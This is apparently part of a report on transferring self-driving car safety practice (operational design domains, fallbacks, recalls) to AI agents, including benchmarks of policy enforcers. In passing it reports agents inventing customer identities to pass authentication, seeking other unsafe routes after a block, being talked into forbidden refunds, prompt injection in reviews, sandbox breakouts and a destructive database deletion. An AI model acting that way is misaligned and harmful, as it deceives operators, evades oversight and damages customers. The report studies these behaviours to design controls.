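Some rules require a later action. If the agent must close every file it opens, it may open a file, because it can close it later, but it may not finish with the file open. Agent-C cannot make the model close the file, though, and a run that ends with the file open counts as an error. The formal guarantee therefore covers only the calls that Agent-C lets through and the runs that end normally.

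When a model's weights are public, Agent-C checks each call while the model is generating it. If the solver rejects a call, Agent-C deletes the text back to the start of the call, makes the rejected version less likely, and has the model try again. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the beginning. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 42% of the retail tasks with the first method and 37% with the second. If a model runs out of attempts, it receives an error message.

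The table gives results for ordinary customers. A task counts as completed only if the agent also kept to the policy.

| Model and tasks | Kept to policy without rules | Completed without rules | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
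| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every agent followed the policy in every run. The design nearly guarantees this, since compliance here means following the rules that Agent-C enforces. The task completion rates are more informative. Enforcement did not lower them for these agents, and it helped the weakest model most. In 17 retail tasks, the customer tried to obtain something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in five of them without Agent-C and in none with it.

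Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec on the open models. With AgentSpec, Qwen3-32B followed the policy in 84% of retail runs and completed 37% of the tasks. It completed 39% of the airline tasks with AgentSpec and 36% with Agent-C, but broke the policy in about a fifth of the AgentSpec runs. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves. AgentSpec's checks can be any Python function, so other developers might have got better results with it.

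### What agents do after a block

In one study, a checker intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most consequential finding in the research on enforcement. They attribute it to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes, such as inventing a customer's identity to get past an authentication step. They give the finding their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it.

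*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) supports a narrower conclusion. The study tested two small open models on τ-bench, with and without a checker. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. When it rejected an action, it gave a reason, and the agent could try again.

Sometimes this worked as intended. In one airline task, the agent was about to change a booking without verifying the customer. After the rejection, it apologised, asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely.

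In their example of an invented identity, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted this, and the benchmark recorded a success. But that agent had no checker, and it invented the identity because the customer withheld one, so the example is not evidence that blocking causes agents to invent information.

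Other figures from the study also suggest that blocking had little effect. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of runs with no rejections or tool errors and in 18.7% of runs with rejections only, so they failed most tasks even when nothing blocked them. In the retail tasks, the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 21.2% of the time without a checker and 21.5% with a checker that had the policy. In both cases, nearly all the successes broke the policy. The near-zero rate of recovery after a safety rejection in retail is based on only three rejections.

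The checker seems to have missed most of the invented identifiers. An audit found made-up or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, which is hard to reconcile with a checker that stopped 94% of violations. A language model that reads a proposed call cannot easily tell whether a customer number came from the database or the agent made it up.

Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that having an action rejected puts the agent in a situation rare in its training. A model that errs on a fraction ε of familiar steps makes about εT errors over T such steps. If each error leads to further unfamiliar situations, the total can instead grow in proportion to εT². Sah and colleagues' data show little sign of this growth within a single turn, since over 95% of rejection sequences contained only one rejection.

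An ordinary program could catch many invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues propose refusing any identifier that does not appear in the results of earlier tool calls. For the first lookup, the program would instead check whether the customer had typed the name and postcode. That check would reject "John Doe" but accept someone who gave another person's name and postcode.

Dantas and colleagues compare how seven systems check identifiers. Six don't check them, and the seventh, Agent-C, does so only partly. Its published rule requires the lookup to return the owner of the order, which would normally block an invented customer. But the rule accepts any email address in the lookup, regardless of where the agent got it. This probably explains some of the contrast between Agent-C's perfect compliance and the very low safe completion that Sah and colleagues found on the same benchmark. They count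 every invented identifier as a violation, while Agent-C's score depends on the rules its developers wrote.

Checking also takes extra computation and time. In Sah and colleagues' tests, the agents with checkers processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per ordinary task, up from 333.

### Traffic law and company policy

Developers of self-driving cars can take many of their rules from traffic law. Legislatures and transport authorities have been writing and revising it for more than a century, and courts decide what its vaguer parts mean. Traffic law applies to everyone on the road, so a car can also use it to predict what other drivers will do. Much of it concerns things that sensors can measure. One rule in AgentSpec's driving tests limits the car to 30 kilometres an hour in fog or rain, and a program can check both the speed and the weather.

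Traffic law doesn't fully specify how to drive, and human drivers use judgement where it falls short. The driving tests list six "laws", but two of them are simply to avoid collisions and to finish the journey. Finishing is included because a car that waits forever behind a parked vehicle may not be breaking any traffic rule. Under Mobileye's fifth rule, a car should break a traffic rule if that is the only way to avoid a crash.

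The closest thing an agent has to traffic law is its operator's policy, like the shop and airline policies in τ-bench. Each policy covers one business, and another business may want the opposite. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adjusts medication doses by itself, which a research laboratory might permit and a hospital might forbid. Laws on fraud and privacy apply to the companies that run agents, but they don't specify which tool calls an agent should refuse. For coding agents, Wang and colleagues started from a benchmark's list of 25 kinds of risk, but nobody knows how much of the harm a coding agent could do falls under them.

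#### Rules written by a language model

Each operator needs its own rules, and a language model could write them. Wang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. For code, its rules caught 87.26% of risky cases the model had not seen. For the household robot, 95.56% of the cases its rules flagged were unsafe, but they caught only 70.96% of the unsafe cases. (The paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which doesn't fit the 70.96% figure.) In driving, its rules prevented the violation in five of the eight scenarios.

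Some of the rules were too narrow and others too broad. A rule to protect configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. Another banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. The rules for traffic lights did not specify what the car should do, and the speed limit for fog applied only in the fast lane. Even a rule that passed its test could make the car drive badly. o1's rule for avoiding collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusts the distances for following and overtaking.

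A rule with the wrong meaning is easy to miss because it still runs. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, another model from 2024, translated plain task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. A checker that enforced a mistranslated rule would approve unsafe actions without any sign of a fault.

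Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better with Agent-C's language. Using rules that Claude wrote from the τ-bench retail policy, Qwen3-8B followed the policy in every run and completed 42.11% of its tasks, the same results as with the hand-written rules. Claude's rules included some unnecessary checks, but these did no harm in the tests. This was a favourable case because the policy was already clear and complete enough for the benchmark's tasks. A faithful translation of a policy also reproduces its gaps, and both AgentSpec and Agent-C allow any action that no rule covers.

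## Restricting where the system operates and what it can reach

Gaps in written rules matter less where few unexpected things can happen. Developers of self-driving cars reduce surprises by choosing in advance which roads, weather and speeds the car will handle, and only letting it drive within those limits.

### The operational design domain

SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation, J3016, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). The ODD can include limits on place, time of day and environment, and it can require certain features of the road or traffic to be present or absent.

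Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The other is a vehicle that stays inside a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A map, a clock and a speedometer are more or less enough to check that the daylight vehicle is inside its domain. The freeway feature also needs a way to assess lane markings and detect roadworks.

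In California a company's ODD is a legal document that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), addressed to the state's Public Utilities Commission, sets out the company's domain line by line:

| Condition | Waymo's approved domain in California |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types, including freeways, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
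| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | Two mapped areas, one in the north of the state and one in the south |

Apart from its geographic limits, Waymo's approved domain excludes little except snow and ice. Waymo sets tighter limits itself, for certain hours, road features or weather, and changes them during operation. For example, the approved domain includes all rain, but Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later it paused the service again because of a forecast (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)).

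### Staying inside the domain and widening it

Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. If they don't have enough evidence, they may have to narrow the conditions. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) adds that a Level 4 system, which needs no human fallback within its defined conditions, should be able to keep itself within them.

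Location is the easiest operating condition to enforce. According to an older page on the website Let's Talk Autonomous Driving, Waymo's passengers could not select a destination outside the approved area, and the software would not plan a route beyond a geofence, a digital boundary around the streets that Waymo had mapped in detail. If a car never plans to cross this boundary, it rarely has to detect that it has crossed it. The maps also gave the cars a reference for spotting changes in the road.

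California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that now let local emergency officials change where cars may operate while the cars are driving. Officials can send a company a temporary no-entry zone, and any of its cars already inside must leave.

Weather and roadworks are harder to account for, because a map made last month doesn't show them. The company can use forecasts and notices of planned closures, but it depends on the car's own sensors and software for anything unannounced.

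Companies widen the domain in stages. Waymo starts with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It validates the system in each new area before driving there without a human. Until November 2025, its California permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). On 21 November, the DMV approved a larger area that includes Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo still needed the Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan before it could carry paying riders there.

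### A year of freeway driving

Waymo began offering freeway routes to some riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025 (Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025)). It has since withdrawn them, brought them back and withdrawn them again.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six events, beginning in Phoenix in April 2026, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that the authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding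 other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise such zones better and slow down in them. Freeway operations resumed on 25 June, and riders in Phoenix got their freeway routes back on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The repair did not solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more incidents with closed lanes. On 6 November it updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. None of these 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury.

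California's freeway ban of 11 November will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo itself suspended freeway driving in the five of its 13 operating areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo also recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it had no final remedy, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

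Waymo could not reliably keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, because the car had to recognise a closed lane when it came to one. It can reliably keep them off freeways altogether, because every freeway is on its map, but that also rules out a lot of driving on open freeways that the cars presumably handled well.

An operator can also narrow a system's domain quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving for all 3,791 affected vehicles at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. A permanent repair was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

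### Sandboxes, tool lists and short-lived credentials

The usual way to restrict an AI agent is least privilege, the security principle of giving a program only the access its task needs. Agents often start with much more. One that runs on a laptop typically inherits everything its user can reach, often including the whole network, the files and any credentials in memory, as Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, warns. Operators can reduce this in several ways:

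- A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer). An agent can delete every file in it without touching the user's own.
- A tool list determines which tools the agent can call. An agent with no email tool can't send email, unless it has a more general tool, such as one that runs code, and a network connection.
- Network limits block connections to all but a few named addresses.
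- A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, and ideally permits only one kind of operation.
- A spending cap refuses payments above a total.

Several of these restrictions might have saved the PocketOS database. In a sandbox without unrelated files, the agent would not have found the token. A token that worked only for web domains, or had expired, would not have let the agent delete a volume.

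An operator needs these limits as well as an ODD. A car inside its ODD can still hit anything it meets, because the ODD only describes the conditions the car can cope with. A sandbox limits what an agent can damage, even on tasks it does badly, but it doesn't test whether the agent can cope with the task.

### A sample domain for a refund agent

Suppose a shop that sells household goods wants an agent to handle refunds. Its domain might look like this:

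| Line of the domain | What can check it |
|---|---|
| Each conversation gets a fresh copy of the agent in its own sandbox | Software |
| The agent can look up an order, issue a refund or pass the case to a person | Software |
| Its tools can connect only to the shop's order system and payment provider | Software |
| Its credential covers only the logged-in customer's orders and expires after 30 minutes | Software, if the login is secure |
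| It refunds an order once, for no more than the price paid and never more than $200 | Software, from the shop's records |
| All copies together refund no more than $5,000 a day | Software, if the copies share a running total |
| The parcel arrived within the last 30 days | Software, if the courier's record is right |
| The item is faulty, or the customer has sent it back unused | Judgement, or an inspection at the warehouse |
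| The case is an ordinary return, with no injury, legal claim or sign of fraud | Judgement |

Even if an attacker takes complete control of what the agent writes, the shop can lose at most $5,000 a day. Without the shared daily limit, 1,000 conversations at $200 each would put $200,000 a day at risk.

The last two lines are more like the conditions in an ODD, and software can't settle them from records. Say a customer bought a $120 heater ten days ago and writes that it caught fire and scorched a wall. The item is faulty, the amount is under the limit and the date is fine, so the refund passes every check that software can make. But the shop may need to warn other buyers, and it may owe this customer far more than $120. An agent that pays the refund and closes the case is within its permissions but outside its domain. Similarly, the Waymo cars that drove between the cones were in an approved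 area and on an approved type of road.

A check for the word "fire" would stop this refund, but it would also stop one for a fireplace screen and miss one for a heater that "went up in flames". A second language model would do better but could still make mistakes. The shop could also copy Waymo and set a broader limit that it can enforce using its records, such as barring the agent from handling electrical goods. People would then have to handle many routine kettle returns, and the agent would still deal with a customer cut by a faulty kitchen knife.

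### Is it easier to limit an agent than a person?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI) that organisations can control agents with methods they already use on people. He is responding to a 2024 warning by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors that organisations might have to cut back on human checks of AI decisions or lose to competitors that did.

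Lee faced a small version of this dilemma while testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It asked for permission so often that he began giving common commands blanket approval. This was fairly safe because the agent could reach only the files in its working directory. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules ran each copy of the agent in a separate virtual machine, so users didn't have to approve individual actions.

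Least privilege is awkward to apply strictly to people, because an employee does many jobs in a week, nobody can predict which documents each job will need, and tight rules slow the work down. Lee points out that an agent can be copied for every task, with each copy given only the files its task requires. The user can delete the copy and try again if the result is bad. Code that looks good still has to pass the checks that many companies already apply to human programmers, such as automated tests, review by an experienced developer and a release to perhaps 1% of users first.

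This is convincing for programming, where a task is usually confined to one project and the result can wait for review. Lee expects that most sandboxes won't need any real user data. The refund agent, however, can't do its job without access to real orders and real money.

For other tasks, nobody can tell beforehand what access the agent will need. An agent that has to find out why sales fell in March may need the sales database, then the advertising accounts, then a manager's emails about a late supplier. The user can approve each request as it comes, which brings back the interruptions that Lee found annoying, or grant access to everything at the start. Lee accepts that an agent becomes more useful with fewer restrictions. A general assistant is appealing largely because it can take on tasks nobody planned for, and in that respect it resembles Lee's employee more than Lee's coding agent.

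Splitting the work among copies of the agent, each with narrow access, helps only partly. One copy could study the sales figures and another the emails, but something has to decide which copies to create and combine what they find. If an agent does this, it needs a fairly broad view of the company, although it may only need to read summaries and may not need permission to change anything.

Lee responds to the worry about competition by arguing that banks and hospitals could already move faster with less oversight but choose not to, because a serious mistake would hurt them more than the delay does. Smaller firms have less reason to be so cautious, and Lee concedes that a video-game start-up might skip formal code review. A reader objected that a sandbox holds only agents that aren't capable enough to break out, and some agents did break out in 2026.

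### Safety in a context of use

Engineers can tell little about whether a list of permissions is safe until they know the system's job. McDermid and colleagues call the traditional approach "downstream" safety because engineers assess the finished product in the setting where people will use it. Their example is one model of humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

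"Upstream" safety deals with a general model's capabilities before anyone has settled on a use. Car engineers can do a limited form of this, because ISO 26262 lets them analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for a flat electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model. A car might have one of these motors at every wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors for the rear wheels only, and covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design.

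The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same figure. Traditional engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, or fewer. In the evaluations that McDermid and colleagues had in mind, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions succeeded tens of per cent of the time. They observe that whether this is acceptable depends on the context of use. Suppose 50 customers a day each try to talk the refund agent into one undeserved payment, and 20% succeed. The shop loses at most $2,000 a day, which a large retailer might tolerate as it does some shoplifting, but the same success rate would be intolerable in an agent that sets drug doses.

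An ODD supplies the missing context, but the knowledge it requires is split between the shop, which knows its customers and products, and the developer, which knows how the model tends to fail. McDermid and colleagues want developers' findings to inform the analysis of each use. They give the example of a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. Engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether the signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

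The refund agent could have the same problem if the shop changed its payment provider. Suppose the old provider counted in cents and the new one counts in dollars. If the agent still enters 5000 for a $50 refund, it pays out $5,000. If the checker also assumes cents, it reads the amount as $50 and approves it.

### Streets, web pages and programs

A road network changes slowly enough for a company to map it. Nearly all of a city's streets are where they were last year. Waymo's trouble on freeways came from the few stretches that workers had changed with signs and cones.

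An agent that browses the web has nothing like this map, because any page can change between two visits. Like a geofence, a network limit restricts where the agent can go, but it doesn't control what the agent finds there. The refund agent's shop would surely approve its own website, but the site carries customer reviews, and anyone can plant a prompt injection in a review.

An agent can also move further from familiar conditions in a single step than a car can. A car 100 metres from the edge of its operating area has several seconds of ordinary street left, whereas the next link an agent opens may lead anywhere. Installing software raises the same difficulty, because when a coding agent installs one library, it often installs a dozen others that the first depends on, and any of them may have changed since the day before.

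Agents have one large advantage over cars, however, because people can build the environment an agent works in. Waymo has to operate in San Francisco as it is, but the operator of a coding agent can give it a copy of the project, fixed versions of every library and no internet connection. Nothing in that environment will change unless the operator or the agent changes it. Exponent gives the example of a mobile robot that engineers have validated for mapped warehouse aisles but not for loading docks or construction sites. A sandboxed coding agent is closer to that robot than to a robotaxi, and its operator can know the agent's domain better than Waymo can know a city.

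An operator can also widen an agent's domain in stages, as Waymo does. The shop might begin with refunds of up to $50 on bedding, have people read the first few hundred conversations, and then raise the limit or add another kind of product. If something goes wrong, the shop can withdraw a tool from every copy of the agent at once, much as Waymo restricted its fleet within a day of the flood. Giving the agent a web browser would be a much larger step, because bedding refunds provide almost no evidence of how it handles web pages written by strangers.

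## What the system does when a check fails

A monitor that detects danger is of little use unless the system can respond with a safer action, which engineers call a fallback. A fallback can also cause harm. This happened in San Francisco in 2023, when a robotaxi moved although it should have stayed still, and again in 2025, when robotaxis failed to move.

### The minimal risk condition

A self-driving car that can't finish its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision. Where the car should stop depends on the road and what has gone wrong. In BSI's examples, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once.

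ISO (2024) distinguishes a straight stop, a stop within the lane and a stop on the shoulder. A longer list from Stanford CIS (2022) also includes stopping in a car park or in front of a hospital emergency department.

The better places usually take more driving to reach. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, therefore matched the fallback to how much of the driving system still worked. A filing by Cruise (2024) to California's Public Utilities Commission lists five "degraded states":

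| State of the car | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Harmless fault | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then return for repair |
| Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the backup system and steer clear of places such as junctions |
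| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

A car in the last state stops in traffic because it can't do anything better. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) warns that the term "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe this is. The term means only a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, and some other response might be safer.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

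On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty self-driving Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

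After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending on the kind of object involved, the side of the car that was hit and the likely severity. The consultancy Exponent, whose analysis is part of Cruise's filing, traced the car's second movement, the pull-over, to two errors. First, the software had the woman's position wrong and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a pull-over instead of an emergency stop. Second, the car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

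Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The fallback worked as designed for a side impact, but this crash was not a side impact.

A second fallback limited the injury. The woman's body made a wheel slip, and the car responded by entering a degraded state. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without this fallback, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software never recognised that a person was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

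Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote help and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. Koopman also suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly.

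Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the driving system and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, so ordinary driving was unlikely to expose the problem before somebody got hurt. Cruise said that with the updated software, the car would have stayed where it first stopped.

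### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But according to Fortune (2025), some cars switched on their hazard lights and stopped before junctions. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

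Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may ask for confirmation before it crosses a junction where the traffic signals are dark. Waymo introduced these requests out of caution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. On the day of a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The company paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began to give the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross more decisively.

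One car waiting an extra minute at a junction does little harm, but many cars waiting for the same reason can block a city. Some of the robotaxis also blocked each other. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. Smart Cities Dive reports that Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable".

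Smith wants SAE's standard to set a floor for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. The comparison with a human driver is useful because it allows some stops in traffic, such as after the Cruise collision, when an attentive driver would have stayed put.

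### Five responses for an agent

When an AI agent fails a check, the software around it can respond in five main ways:

1. Refuse the action.
2. Substitute another action, as ReGuard's learned recovery policy does.
3. Pause the agent and keep its place in the task while a program or a person investigates.
4. Undo what the agent has already done.
5. Shut the agent down and withdraw its credentials.

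Refusal and substitution stop an action before it happens, so nobody has to reverse it. However, a substitute needs its own check, and a refusal doesn't undo earlier steps. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old insurance policy and a checker then refuses the purchase of the new one, the customer has no insurance.

Pausing the agent is safe only if the situation stays stable while it waits. A login may expire during the pause, or a half-finished change may lock records that other programs need. Shutting the agent down has the same problem, and it may not stop everything, because programs the agent started can keep running. Both responses work best when the agent's earlier steps are either harmless if left unfinished or easy to reverse.

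### Making actions reversible

Agents have an advantage over cars because many digital actions, such as deleting the "old_results" folder, can wait, and operators can make many of them reversible.

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it, so a checker can detect that a deletion would remove 40,000 records before any are deleted. A dry run doesn't make the command reversible, and its report may be out of date by the time the real command runs.

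A staged change, like the limited software releases that Lee describes, leaves less to undo if it turns out to be bad.

A backup can restore an earlier state, but anything people have added since is lost. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, which PocketOS's backups were not.

A delayed commit records an action but holds back its effect. Many databases offer this through transactions, which are groups of changes that a program can discard until it confirms them. An email system could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and Railway similarly delays deletions by 48 hours. The delay helps only if someone or something checks the action before the delay ends.

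Some actions cannot be undone. After a message leaks, the sender can only limit the damage, for example by changing any passwords it contained. A company can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient may refuse or have disappeared. A car that drifts out of its lane usually has a moment to steer back, but an agent can do all the harm in a single request, so the system has to check irreversible actions before the tool runs.

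### Recovery and rollback in a simulated robot

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built recovery into a separate layer between an AI agent and the robot it controls. Each capability the agent can request comes with a description of its risks, the conditions it requires and how to reverse it. To reverse a grasp, for example, the robot lets go of the object and draws back its arm.

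The layer checks each request before the robot moves, and it can reduce the speed or force instead of refusing. A watcher then monitors the movement. If something goes wrong, a recovery manager can retry a limited number of times, run a recovery routine, return to an earlier safe state, ask a person or end the task. The choice depends on the setting. A simulated robot may retry a failed grasp, while a real one holding a glass may have to pause until a person confirms what to do, because reversing the grasp by letting go could break the glass.

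The researchers compared this design with five others in simulation, using 1,000 randomised trials:

| Design | Unauthorised actions blocked | Recovery from failures |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each capability | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| Filter based on a written "constitution" | 96.2% | 32.0% |
| Two-stage filter before the action | 96.2% | 38.3% |
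| Full design with watcher and recovery manager | 96.2% | 90.7% |

The two filters blocked as many unauthorised actions as the full design, but robots using them recovered from failures about as rarely as a robot with no checks. In a separate test, removing the recovery manager from the full design cut its recovery rate from 93.0% to 31.1%.

These figures are weak evidence of how well a real robot would recover, because the simulation's settings determine much of the result. Qin and colleagues set the watcher's average chance of detecting a violation at 60%, and it detected 61.3%. The robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of cases. Rollback to an earlier state succeeded only 53.3% of the time. Each attempt had a roughly 90% chance of success where the capability supported rollback, but some capabilities didn't. One of these was inspecting an area, which presumably leaves nothing to undo, so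 the low figure doesn't show how often the robot was stuck in a dangerous position.

### A database move that stops halfway

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move a million orders to a new server. The agent first switches the website to the new server, then moves the orders in batches of 10,000, deleting each batch from the old server after copying it. After 60 batches, a monitor detects that the new database cuts off delivery addresses after 50 characters. Customers have placed 300 new orders by then.

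| Response | What the shop can lose |
|---|---|
| Continue | The ends of long addresses in the other 400,000 orders |
| Stop | Cancellations and other changes to the 400,000 orders that the website can't find |
| Switch the website back to the old server | The use of 600,000 moved orders and 300 new ones |
| Restore last night's backup | Every order and change since the backup |

To recover well, the shop holds customers' changes in a queue, corrects the address field and copies the remaining orders. It then restores the missing parts of the first 600,000 addresses from the backup and applies the queued changes. These steps are ordinary, but a general-purpose monitor that can only allow or block an action can't carry them out, so somebody has to prepare the procedure for this particular move.

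It would be better for the agent to first copy all the orders while the website still used the old server, then repeat each new change on the copy, and compare the two before switching. Until the switch, the agent could always fall back by discarding the copy. After the switch, the website could keep sending changes to both servers so that the shop could still go back to the old one. A person or a scheduled program would delete the old data a month later. The move would take longer and need twice the storage for a while, but the system could still recover after every command, as Sha's condition requires.

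A trial run might also have caught the fault. If one order in 100 has a long address, a trial of 1,000 randomly chosen orders would almost certainly include some. If only one order in 1,000 has one, the trial would miss them all about 37% of the time.

### Testing the fallback

A fallback needs its own design and its own tests, which is the lesson from cars that transfers most directly to AI agents. A fallback often runs when something has already gone wrong, so the information it depends on may be wrong too. ISO's standard sets out test procedures for the straight stop and the stop in lane, but it doesn't cover how a car detects that it needs one. Cruise's car was able to pull over, but it wrongly selected that fallback when a person was underneath it.

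The shop could rehearse the database move on a copy and interrupt the agent after every step, including between copying a batch and deleting it. After each interruption, a program would run the recovery procedure and count the orders. The shop should also repeat the test with the backup service offline and the agent's login expired, since a real failure may disable those too.

An operator with many agents has to test them together, as the power cut showed. If a payment provider fails, 500 refund agents may all pause at once, and when the provider recovers, they may all retry in the same second and overload it. Qin and colleagues warn that recovery software can also retry forever if nobody has defined when it should stop.

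The software that enforces the limits can crash too. Qin and colleagues' layer is designed to halt all actions if it crashes, although they acknowledge that halting can itself cause a failure when time is short. In the database move, a halt between batches is easier to recover from than one mid-batch. The shop could therefore let the current batch finish before halting, but only if the program that finishes it can run without the crashed layer.

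## Human supervisors, remote helpers and approval prompts

Many fallbacks end with a person who takes over or decides what happens next. When Uber tested a self-driving Volvo on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, an employee sat behind the wheel to take control in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

### The Tempe crash

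NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
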